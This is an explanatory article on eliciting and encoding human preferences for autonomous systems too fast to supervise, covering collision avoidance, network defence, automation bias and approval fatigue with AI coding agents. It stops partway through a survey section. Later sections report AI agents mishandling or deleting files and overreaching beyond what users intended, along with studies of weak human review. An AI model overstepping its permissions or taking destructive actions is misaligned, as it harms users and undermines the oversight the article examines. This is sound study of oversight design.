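# Specifying and eliciting human preferences for autonomous systems that act faster than people can supervise

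## Why preferences must be settled before a fast system acts

An autonomous system is a machine or program that performs a task on its own once a person has switched it on. Thermostats and air bags are examples that worry few people. The harder cases are systems whose actions have serious consequences and happen too quickly for anyone to approve them first or stop them halfway. The people responsible for such a system have to decide beforehand what they want it to do, including in situations they would rather think about when they arise. Researchers use *elicitation* to mean any structured procedure for finding out what someone prefers. Specification then turns the answer into something a machine can follow.

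In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained why people need to settle what they want from a fast machine before it acts. He observed that people steer by feedback, seeing what a machine is doing and then correcting it. If the machine works through its data faster than they can follow, they may not know when to press the off switch until it is too late. So when an action is both too fast to interrupt and impossible to undo, the machine's makers should be sure they have put in "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". If a fast action can be reversed, people still have a chance to correct it afterward.

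Aircraft collision avoidance is the best documented of the fast systems. Onboard equipment tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off when another one comes too close. The UK CAA's guidance for flight crews, *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, puts the first warning 15 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. Automated network defence software watches a computer network for intruders and can cut off a machine that looks compromised. AI software agents are programs built around a language model. A person gives one a goal in ordinary words, and it runs commands, edits files and sends messages, often many a minute, faster than most people could read them.

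### Policies, rewards and preferences

A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. In ACAS X, the newer collision avoidance system sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the policy is a very large table. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) describes how the system uses the table in flight. Once a second, it takes in sensor readings and estimates the probability of each possible position and motion of the other aircraft. It looks up a penalty for every available action in each of those possible situations, weights the penalties by the probabilities and selects the action with the lowest total. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, giving no alert had a penalty of 0.8 and levelling off a penalty of 0.1, so the system told the pilot to level off. Engineers did the deliberating years before the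 flight, when they computed the table.

The costs come from a *reward function*, the numerical score that designers train or program a system to maximise (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014) lists values that the FAA's designers could adjust. A near mid-air collision scores −1. An alert scores −0.01, and so does a reversal, where an instruction to climb is followed by one to descend. Strengthening an earlier instruction scores −0.009, and being clear of conflict scores 0.0001. A computer uses numbers like these and a model of how aircraft and pilots behave to work out which action gives the best expected total in each situation.

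Together, the first two values mean that one near-collision counts as much as a hundred alerts. If we ignore the smaller terms, an alert is worth giving whenever it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. That threshold reflects people's judgement about how much nuisance to flight crews a given amount of safety is worth, which aerodynamics can't determine. It came from a tuning process that fed analysts' preferences back into the score.

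Near-collisions and alerts are two *attributes*, meaning measurable aspects of an outcome that people care about. A *trade-off weight* is the number that sets how much one counts against the other. Alerts need a weight because the older system, TCAS II, gives them during many normal and safe operations. A better design can improve both attributes at once. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that ACAS X cut the risk of mid-air collision by 59% and unnecessary disruptive alerts by 25% compared with TCAS II. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, a later document from the UN's civil aviation agency, gives a smaller reduction of about 20% in near-collisions for the version meant for large aircraft, again with fewer unnecessary alerts. Whatever the design, someone still has to decide how many extra alerts a further reduction in risk would justify.

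Leaving an attribute out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Wiener's example was a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy.

A system can also embody preferences without a reward function. Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS II by hand, so that it alerts if the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds. Castle gives the example of shortening a time threshold from 40 seconds to 35. Engineers making that change would accept later warnings in exchange for fewer of them, without assigning a score to either. For ACAS X, according to Castle, engineers instead put their effort into defining what counts as good performance, and the computer generates the rule.

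In its simplest form, a *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. Designers usually also need to know how much worse the lower-ranked outcome is. They can learn this from *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want in words, ratings or instructions, or from *revealed preferences*, which are what people's actual choices imply.

People's stated preferences can conflict with their choices. A hospital's head of IT might write in a policy memo that protecting patient records comes before everything else, yet repeatedly let suspicious servers run until evening over the course of a year to avoid interrupting the wards. A defence program following the memo would cut servers off at the slightest sign of trouble, while one following the record of choices would wait. It would be rash to assume that the record shows the person's true preferences, because they may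 have believed those particular alarms were false, in which case the choices reflect their beliefs more than their values.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role describe their position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives plain definitions of these terms that carry over easily to a network defence program.

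With a human *in the loop*, people control the program by *approval*. An analyst must review the case and agree before the program takes a server offline, and if no analyst is available, the server stays online. With a human *on the loop*, people control the program by *veto*. It takes the server offline by itself, following a rule someone set in advance, and the analyst watching it must intervene in time to prevent that. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the program is running, so people must specify what they want from it, including where it may run and what it may touch, before they switch it on.

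These labels apply to individual tasks rather than whole machines. A self-driving car may steer itself while its passenger chooses the destination. The label "out of the loop" also doesn't indicate how dangerous a machine is. Scharre and Horowitz point out that it applies to both a toaster and a landmine.

The same equipment can also fall into different categories of human control depending on what its owners decide. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final call on each target. The terms remain unsettled, and in 2026 the White House ordered a review of the Pentagon directive that sets the official US categories.

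A human veto is of little use if the system acts before the person can use it. If an analyst needs ten seconds to understand an alarm and the program finishes in two, the analyst cannot intervene in time, even if the manual describes them as "on the loop". Requiring human approval can also fail to give the person control. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) treats the person and the machine as running separate decision cycles, possibly at very different speeds. It uses a hypothetical airport where an AI system recommends the order in which aircraft should land. One of the failures it lists is a recommendation that takes the controller too long to understand. The controller may then start ignoring the system, or may accept its advice without understanding it, which leaves the decision to the system even though a human approves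 it.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that where a system outruns human reactions and makes real-time monitoring impossible, designers may have to reduce the speed or scope of its decisions until people can keep up. This is often reasonable for an AI agent editing files, where there is little need to hurry. It does not help with collision avoidance, where the other aircraft's approach determines how quickly the system must act. The paper also describes problems that slowing down does not solve. People who watch a reliable system for long periods lose attention, and they tend to trust its output even against the evidence.

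Some writers therefore emphasise what people do beforehand. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the loop language should go, because it falsely implies continuous oversight that even ordinary weapons do not have. His example is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but when more threats arrive than one person can track, the operator switches it to engage them automatically. For Horowitz, people exercise judgement when they authorise the system and when they switch it to automatic. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* similarly separates a "firing loop" from a "policy loop", in which people can exert control by writing the rules that a weapon will follow. Saxton (2026), in *What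 does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, uses the term "front-loaded" for this role, in which a person sets how the system should behave and then lets it run.

This is a fair description of how such systems work, but they require the operator to foresee a great deal. Saxton notes that Phalanx in automatic mode will also engage a manned aircraft that strays into its range. Whoever turned on that mode authorised this too, whether or not they thought of it.

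### The server and the 400 minutes

A hypothetical case shows what settling preferences beforehand involves. A defence program sees odd traffic from one server. It can isolate the server, which will cause a 20-minute outage while staff check it, or it can wait, with a 5% chance that the traffic is an intrusion and ends in a breach.

To compare the two, the program needs both harms on one scale. Let *B* be the number of minutes of outage that would be as bad as a breach. Isolating the server does harm equal to 20 minutes of outage, and waiting does harm equal to 0.05 × *B* minutes on average, so isolating is better when *B* is greater than 400. Someone who thinks a breach is about as bad as losing the server for three hours (180 minutes) should want the program to wait, since the average harm from waiting is then only 9 minutes. If they think a breach is as bad as a week of downtime (roughly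 10,000 minutes), that average rises to 500 minutes, and they should want the server isolated at once.

The program can estimate the 5% from data, but it cannot get *B* that way, because *B* is a fact about what people care about. Someone has to set *B* before an intrusion, because the intruder may need only seconds and the person the program would ask may be asleep.

In a sense, the preference is always settled before the system acts. Suppose a programmer with no instructions on the matter writes a rule that isolates a server once the chance of a breach reaches 50%, because that threshold seems sensible. That rule fits only one value of *B*, which is 20 minutes divided by the threshold, or 40 minutes.

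| Rule in the program | How bad a breach must be for the rule to make sense |
|---|---|
| Isolate at a 1% chance or higher | 2,000 minutes of outage |
| Isolate at a 5% chance or higher | 400 minutes |
| Isolate at a 50% chance or higher | 40 minutes |
| Never isolate | 20 minutes at most |

The sensible-looking 50% rule treats a breach as no worse than 40 minutes offline. Few organisations would agree to that if asked directly, and the programmer probably would not either. Yet the programmer has made that judgement for everyone whose data is on the server.

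Real incidents involve factors that this calculation leaves out. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, a 2012 manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that disconnecting a machine can itself cause damage, because some malicious programs regularly contact another computer and overwrite or encrypt the whole disk when the contact fails. If isolating carried even a 1% chance of harm as bad as a breach, its expected loss would be 20 + 0.01 × *B*, and the break-even point would rise from 400 minutes to 500. The manual's criteria for choosing a response also include preserving evidence, which the calculation omits. Using averages also assumes that people are indifferent to risk, and someone who especially dreads a rare disaster would isolate sooner.

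None of this is a reason to leave the number out. The same manual says that decisions such as disconnecting a system are much easier when an organisation has set its strategy in advance, and it tells organisations to first define the risks they will accept. That advice was for human responders under pressure. The manual's successor, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), suggests that organisations also consider letting security software take some containment steps automatically, such as moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. It recommends that staff remain able to choose such steps by hand, instead of or in addition to the automatic ones.

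An organisation that follows the suggestion has to supply its own *B*, and will face the same difficulties as the designers of aircraft equipment and AI agents: finding out what people want in enough detail to distinguish 400 minutes from 4,000, checking that the finished system does it, and determining what control people still have while it runs.

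## Working out which decisions a person can still supervise

Few organisations need to decide everything in advance, because they can leave some of the judgement to a person wherever that person has time to review a case and stop a mistake. To find those cases, designers can list the kinds of decision a system makes and ask how much time each one allows, how many arrive, and whether anyone can undo the result. The answers often differ between tasks within one system. For example, an analyst who can't act fast enough to stop a cyber-defence program from isolating a server may have a week to approve its deletion of old files.

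### The 12-second sum

A decision's *time budget* is the time between when a system needs the decision and when it is too late. A person can supervise the decision only if their response can take effect within that time. Suppose a hospital's defence program detects an intruder who will reach the patient records in 12 seconds, and it may isolate the server only if an analyst approves. The analyst takes 2 seconds to notice the alarm, 5 to understand it and 3 to decide. The approval takes 1 second to travel over the network, and isolating the server takes another 2. The total is 13 seconds, so the intruder reaches the records 1 second before the server is isolated.

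Switching from approval to veto does not give the analyst more time. Suppose the program waits as long as it safely can and then acts by itself. Isolating the server takes 2 seconds, so it has to start at second 10, but the analyst's veto (2 + 5 + 3 + 1) arrives at second 11. An approval would also arrive one second late. If the program needs approval, the intruder reaches the records, whereas if it acts unless vetoed, the server goes offline, perhaps because of a false alarm. Someone has to decide beforehand which mistake is more acceptable.

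A faster network link would bring the total down to 12, but that would not be enough either, because people vary in how quickly they respond. The best measurements of this come from cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle and then ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. In one analysis they cite of 520 cases, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to start steering or braking deliberately, but the averages of individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution also has a long tail of slow drivers, so a system designed around the average gives a fair number of people too little time.

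Liang and colleagues therefore treat the time budget as the time a driver needs plus a buffer. In the studies where they could calculate both, drivers needed 2.65 seconds on average and the recommended budgets left a buffer of 6 seconds. Nobody has shown that this ratio of buffer to response time holds for security analysts. If it did, the 10 seconds of human time in the hospital example would require a buffer of more than 20 seconds. Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds, which may be too short for most of them in real traffic. Suggested budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Very long budgets also cause problems, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

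How quickly someone can take over depends as much on the circumstances as on the person. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that people take over faster when the situation is urgent, when they are not holding a device or looking at something else, and when they have already taken over once in the experiment. Sound and vibration work better than a visual signal alone. Age made no consistent difference. When average times were longer, individual times also varied more. An organisation that times its analysts during a rehearsed drill will probably underestimate how long they would take on a night shift.

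### Forty alerts an hour

The time sum assumes that the person has nothing else to do. A much slower kind of alert might leave half an hour before any harm is done and need two minutes of an analyst's attention, so each one passes the test easily on its own. But if 40 arrive every hour, they need 80 minutes of attention, and one analyst has only 60.

The analyst clears 30 alerts an hour, but the backlog keeps growing by 10 an hour. After an hour and a half, 15 alerts are waiting and a new one has to wait 30 minutes, by which time it is too late. At the end of an eight-hour shift, the backlog is 80 alerts, or two hours and 40 minutes of work.

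A second analyst solves this, since two analysts have 120 minutes of review time an hour. Cutting the flow to exactly 30 alerts an hour would not be enough, because alerts come in bunches and an analyst cannot save idle minutes for later. The standard formula for a simple queue, with random arrivals and reviews of varying length averaging two minutes, gives an average wait of 2 minutes when the analyst is busy half the time, 8 minutes at 80%, and 18 minutes at 90%. This wait counts toward the total time each alert takes. If each alert must be handled within ten minutes, an analyst can usually keep up with 15 an hour but often cannot keep up with 27.

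In practice the queue may never appear, because people speed up under this kind of load. An analyst who spends 90 seconds on each alert instead of two minutes can review 40 an hour, but only by taking no breaks. The log will then show that a person reviewed every alert, but not how much thought went into each review.

### What can be undone

People have longer to supervise a decision if they can reverse it. When the program isolates a server that staff can safely reconnect, the analyst has until the outage starts to do lasting harm to step in. That might take minutes for a ward's drug charts and days for the canteen menu. The program can therefore act within its 12 seconds, and the analyst can correct it afterwards.

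Designers need to ask the same question about doing nothing. A 20-minute outage ends, but nobody can recall patient records once an intruder has copied them, so the case for letting the program act first is strong when records are at risk. Designers should also check that an action is reversible, since cutting a connection can cause the malicious programs described earlier to wipe a disk.

Some companies already grade actions in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a ten-point scale for the harm done by the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scale combines how permanent the damage is with how far it spreads, and both matter in deciding what a person should see first.

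The person asked to approve a request may be unable to tell where it falls on such a scale. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that mishandled files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks like a routine installation, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

### What people do with the time they have

A person could supervise a decision that passes all these tests, but they may not do so. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its bad advice, and its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

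*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments by Volvo Cars in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the car in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Despite these reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. That figure combines cars and bags, and a driver might reasonably worry less about hitting a bag.

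The researchers think the drivers saw the object and expected the car to deal with it. They completed the first step in the time sum, noticing, but never reached the decision to act. Gaze tracking would have classified them as attentive.

Drivers also struggle when the veto has to come within a second or two. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* tested 32 people in a simulator. When the automation reached its limit in a bend, none of them kept the car out of the oncoming lane. Having to return their hands to the wheel lengthened their steering reactions to between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. In a second scenario, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override the brakes by pressing the accelerator, although the researchers had described the system to half the group in the terms a car manual uses. *Predicting takeover response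 to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studied steering failures that came with no warning. Response times depended on how severe the failure was and how much else the driver had in mind, and the paper's model predicted frequent unsafe outcomes in plausible situations.

In other jobs, the person has to judge a recommendation under time pressure. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked members of the public to prescribe medicine to imaginary sick aliens by working through a set of rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with on-screen timers that suggested a minute per patient and some without.

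Among people who saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, the timers cut the average time from 76 seconds to 41. The share of poor recommendations they followed rose from 41% to 59%, but their accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The score of people working without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. So the advice helped more under time pressure, but people were worse at catching its mistakes, which a manager looking only at the overall score would hardly notice.

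People who had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's followed 44% of the poor recommendations under time pressure, but took 55 seconds. Those who relied heavily on the AI in the first half of the session also did so in the second. The less reliant half of the participants did better than the AI alone, even under time pressure, but the more reliant half did not. The value of human supervision may therefore depend a good deal on who is supervising.

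An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, gave a weaker result. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. They followed 51% of poor recommendations without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could have been chance. People who had worked with a timer tended to keep working quickly after it was removed, which blurred the comparison. If the same happens at work, time pressure may still affect people's decisions after it ends.

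*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared time pressure with the threat of losing money. Its 302 participants judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which unaided people do little better than guessing. They gave an answer, saw an AI verdict that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. In one condition, they earned a bonus only for a correct answer within 30 seconds. They took 20 seconds on average, well under the limit, compared with 30 when there was no limit, and they were less accurate. They also seemed worse both at accepting good advice and at rejecting bad advice, although neither change was significant in the statistical model.

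People who stood to lose 80 cents for each wrong answer spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the AI's verdict, but their accuracy changed little. When the screen highlighted the words behind the verdict, the possible loss made them better at accepting correct advice than highlighting alone did. When a chatbot gave a written explanation, the possible loss made them worse at this. Raising the stakes for the person on duty is evidently not a dependable way to improve supervision.

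These participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts on part of their normal work, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, and again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half the images.

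The AI cut the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Yet in 38 of 560 judgements, about 7%, an expert who had been on the right side of an important clinical threshold switched to the wrong side, in line with an incorrect AI output. The reverse happened 29 times, when an expert switched from the wrong side to the right side, in line with a correct output. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

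There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4. Across all images, the experts' reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it. More experienced experts relied on it less.

Other experiments had different results. In *Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice from an AI or a human. Given enough time, they were biased against an AI that was right only 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced that bias but did not make them rely more on an AI that was right 80% of the time. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time to reconsider after seeing the AI's answer usually made them rely on it less.

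One explanation that fits many of these results is that people in a hurry keep the answer they already have. This is often the AI's answer if its recommendation is on the screen from the start, or their own if they have already committed to one. Haduong and Smith's results do not fit this explanation neatly. If it is right, though, the order in which a screen presents information could matter as much as the time it allows.

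Laboratory studies may also exaggerate automation bias. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. All four studies that did not find it used experts doing work that suited their expertise, and where experts on realistic tasks did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker. This is some reassurance about professionals who have a manageable number of cases, but people who supervise AI agents often have hundreds.

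### Approval requests in the field

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these requests. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they can refuse when there is something to consider.

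In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers completed a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check had allowed. Adding this kind of human approval to the automated check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

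Anthropic published these results while making the automated check its default setting in August 2026, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Independent surveys suggest that people with more at stake behave similarly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was still 61%. The share who often did so was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for access to the internet or outside services. Volume is part of the problem, as 69% agreed that line-by-line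 review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more than others did, for six of the seven types of action. The sample was not representative and a survey cannot establish causes, but these results offer little support for the idea that warnings or training would fix the problem.

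*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports involved both problems.

Approvals can also mislead anyone who treats them as revealed preferences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. How closely participants examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the task's importance, the possible consequences and the time they had. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, but a system that learned from the 97% approval rate would infer that its users want almost everything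 allowed.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic usage data showing that newcomers approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Encouragingly, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newcomers. They appear to be replacing approval of each action with watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

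A person's ability to supervise a system may also weaken with use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a system erodes the skills needed to do it, so people are least prepared for the rare cases in which those skills matter most.

The war in Ukraine raises the same problem with far higher stakes. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, describes Avengers, an AI platform that searches drone and camera footage and identifies up to 12,000 Russian military assets a week. Avengers does not fire weapons, and people check the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. The writers ask when exhausted staff start to rubber-stamp recommendations they cannot properly re-examine, and they say this has already happened in other conflicts, including Gaza.

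The number of people needed to check every target depends on how long each check takes. At two minutes per target, checking 12,000 targets a week takes 400 hours, which is full-time work for ten people and well within an army's means. At 20 minutes each, it takes 4,000 hours, or a hundred people. A large number of targets is therefore evidence that careful checking would take many people, but not of how carefully anyone checks. The planted commands are better evidence of that.

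Ukraine's Octopus drone poses the opposite problem. It intercepts Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The writers argue that in a mass attack, requiring approval could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors fire within fractions of a second under rules people set beforehand. They note that US policy also allows supervised systems to select and engage targets by themselves in time-critical defence.

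Keeping a person in a role that they cannot really perform also exposes them to blame when the system fails. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column in The Straits Times, borrows the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs this blame, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An analyst who had 12 seconds to do a 13-second job would be in that position.

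### Sorting the decisions

Requiring a person's approval suits decisions that are slow, few and hard to undo, provided that waiting does little harm. The system must allow enough time for the request to wait in a queue and for a slow or distracted person to answer it. Giving a person a veto suits decisions where the system has to act first but the person can still stop or reverse the action before it does lasting damage. The remaining decisions need rules set in advance, which can include bans. The system should not take a fast, irreversible action if nobody can write a rule for it that they would trust.

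An article in The Cipher Brief recommends a written statement for each type of military mission, explaining whether people are in, on or out of the loop, why, and the trade-offs in speed, survivability and the risk of escalation. A hospital or software company could do the same, which would at least require someone to work out the trade-offs.

Moving a decision into the last group does not make it safe. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three ways of supervising a simulated day of agent actions: approving each action, having an automated model review them, and setting one standing rule beforehand for each category of consequence. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and that a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they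 came up. People can be as careless when setting a rule as when approving an action, and a bad rule applies to every action it covers.

The table sorts some of the decisions discussed so far. Apart from the collision avoidance times, the time and volume entries are only indicative.

| Decision | Time available | Volume | Can people undo it? | Form of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old patient records | Days | A few a year | No | Approval |
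| Accepting an agent's plan for a large software change | Hours | A few a day | Mostly, until release | Approval |
| Changing a live database | Usually hours | A few a week | Often not | Approval |
| Isolating a server that staff can safely reconnect | Seconds | A few a day | Yes | Veto: the program acts, and an analyst reconnects the server if it was wrong |
| Editing files that have a backup | Seconds | Hundreds a day | Yes | Veto |
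| Handling 40 alerts an hour with one analyst | Half an hour each | More than one person can review | Varies | Rules set in advance for routine alerts, approval for the few that remain |
| Sending confidential data outside the company | Seconds | Varies | No | Rules set in advance: a ban, which only a person can lift |
| Choosing a collision avoidance instruction for pilots | 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach | Rare for any one crew | No | Rules set in advance |
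| Intercepting drones in a mass attack | Fractions of a second | Many at once | No | Rules set in advance, with a person able to shut the system down |

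## Choosing whose preferences count and what to ask about

A rule set in advance encodes somebody's preferences, and the people affected by a system often want different things from it. At the hospital, the analyst on duty, the network's managers and the patients whose records it holds might each give a different value for *B*, the number of minutes of outage that would be as bad as a breach. Someone therefore has to decide whom to ask before asking for the number.

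Operators have a good claim to a say because they know the work. A hospital analyst, for example, has seen which servers the wards depend on. An analyst who thinks the settings are foolish may also switch the program off. But analysts change with every shift, and a leak of patient records does them little personal harm.

Owners and commanders are responsible for the result and can see needs beyond a single shift. They may also have good reasons to change the aim. Matt Turek, a programme manager at the US military's research agency DARPA, said in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) that fixed risk values would not suit the military because a commander's intent changes from one scenario to the next. But if the choice is left to owners, they may count mainly the costs that affect their own budget.

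The people affected have the most to lose, which is a reason to ask them. For weapons, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) argue in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* that designers should build in values that citizens hold, because the armed forces in a democracy act on citizens' behalf. But affected people are numerous and hard to reach, and many know little about the technology.

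These groups can answer different questions. Patients can best judge how bad a leaked diagnosis would be, and nurses know what 20 minutes without drug charts does to a ward. The analyst can look up how often the alarms are false, since that is a question of fact. Someone with authority over the whole system still has to combine the answers.

### From broad aims to things a machine can measure

Most people will start with aims like "keep patients safe", which no program can score. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a procedure for turning such aims into a reward function, using a self-driving car as the example.

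The designer begins by listing every aim anyone can think of, then asks why each one matters and keeps asking until the answer is something people want for its own sake. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both about saving time, "avoid tolls" is about money, and "drive smoothly" is about the passenger's comfort. The idea comes from Ralph Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), which advises people to work out what they value before they look at their options.

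Skipping this step can produce strange behaviour. A car rewarded for avoiding traffic might take an empty road for 40 minutes to escape a ten-minute jam, while a car rewarded for a quick trip would wait in the jam.

Next, the designer chooses a measure for each aim, such as trip time in seconds, cost in dollars or a passenger's satisfaction rating. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, which is how quickly acceleration changes. Relying on either alone is risky, because a car that brakes hard to avoid a child also produces a high peak. Shi and Knox also suggest breaking an aim that nobody can measure into more concrete parts, or replacing something the system can't observe during training with one of its causes. If the system could exploit a measure, they suggest adding several others, so that it can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what people wanted.

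The list probably contains duplicates. To find them, the designer draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A variable is "covered" if it is part of the score, or if all its direct causes are covered. Each variable also has a burden, such as the difficulty of measuring it. An algorithm then finds the least burdensome set that covers everything the designer wants to account for. If two variables influence each other, as trip time and collisions do, the designer keeps only the arrow from the one that can be measured first.

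Suppose that isolating a server at the hospital for 20 minutes also postpones some appointments, and that *B* already takes those into account. If the program scores the postponed appointments separately, as harm equal to another 20 minutes of outage, it counts the outage as 40 minutes. At a 5% chance of a breach, the program would then isolate the server only if *B* is above 800, instead of 400. A hospital with a *B* of 600 would want the server isolated, but its program would wait.

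Removing duplicates this way depends on an accurate map. A 20-minute outage at three in the morning may postpone nothing, while one at ten might postpone dozens of appointments, so counting only the minutes would not account for the postponed appointments. The steps are also in some tension, because asking "why" moves the designer from means to ends, while replacing an effect with its causes can lead back to means. Because the framework uses a simple weighted sum, it may also miss cases where two causes do more harm together than separately.

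The last step fits the trade-off weights by having someone compare pairs of made-up outcomes. Shi and Knox rely on existing optimisation methods to keep the number of comparisons low, and they report no trial with real users. They also don't specify who should make the comparisons. Who takes part matters from the first step, because comparing outcomes later won't recover an aim that nobody listed. If only analysts write the list, they might cover servers thoroughly but leave out a patient's embarrassment.

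### What 1,980 Australians bought

From March to May 2023, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked members of the public to help design two military systems, a submarine that clears mines and a drone that drops bombs. Engineers, lawyers, ethicists and campaign groups had helped choose the design features on offer. Each feature had a price, and participants could afford about a quarter of the total, so they couldn't call every value important as they could in an ordinary survey. They also explained their choices in writing.

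By default, the submarine could detonate a mine by itself when it was 99% sure it had found one. Of the participants, 31% left it fully autonomous and 61% paid for it to ask permission when it was less than 99% sure. Only 6% wanted it always to ask, and 1% wanted hourly monitoring as well.

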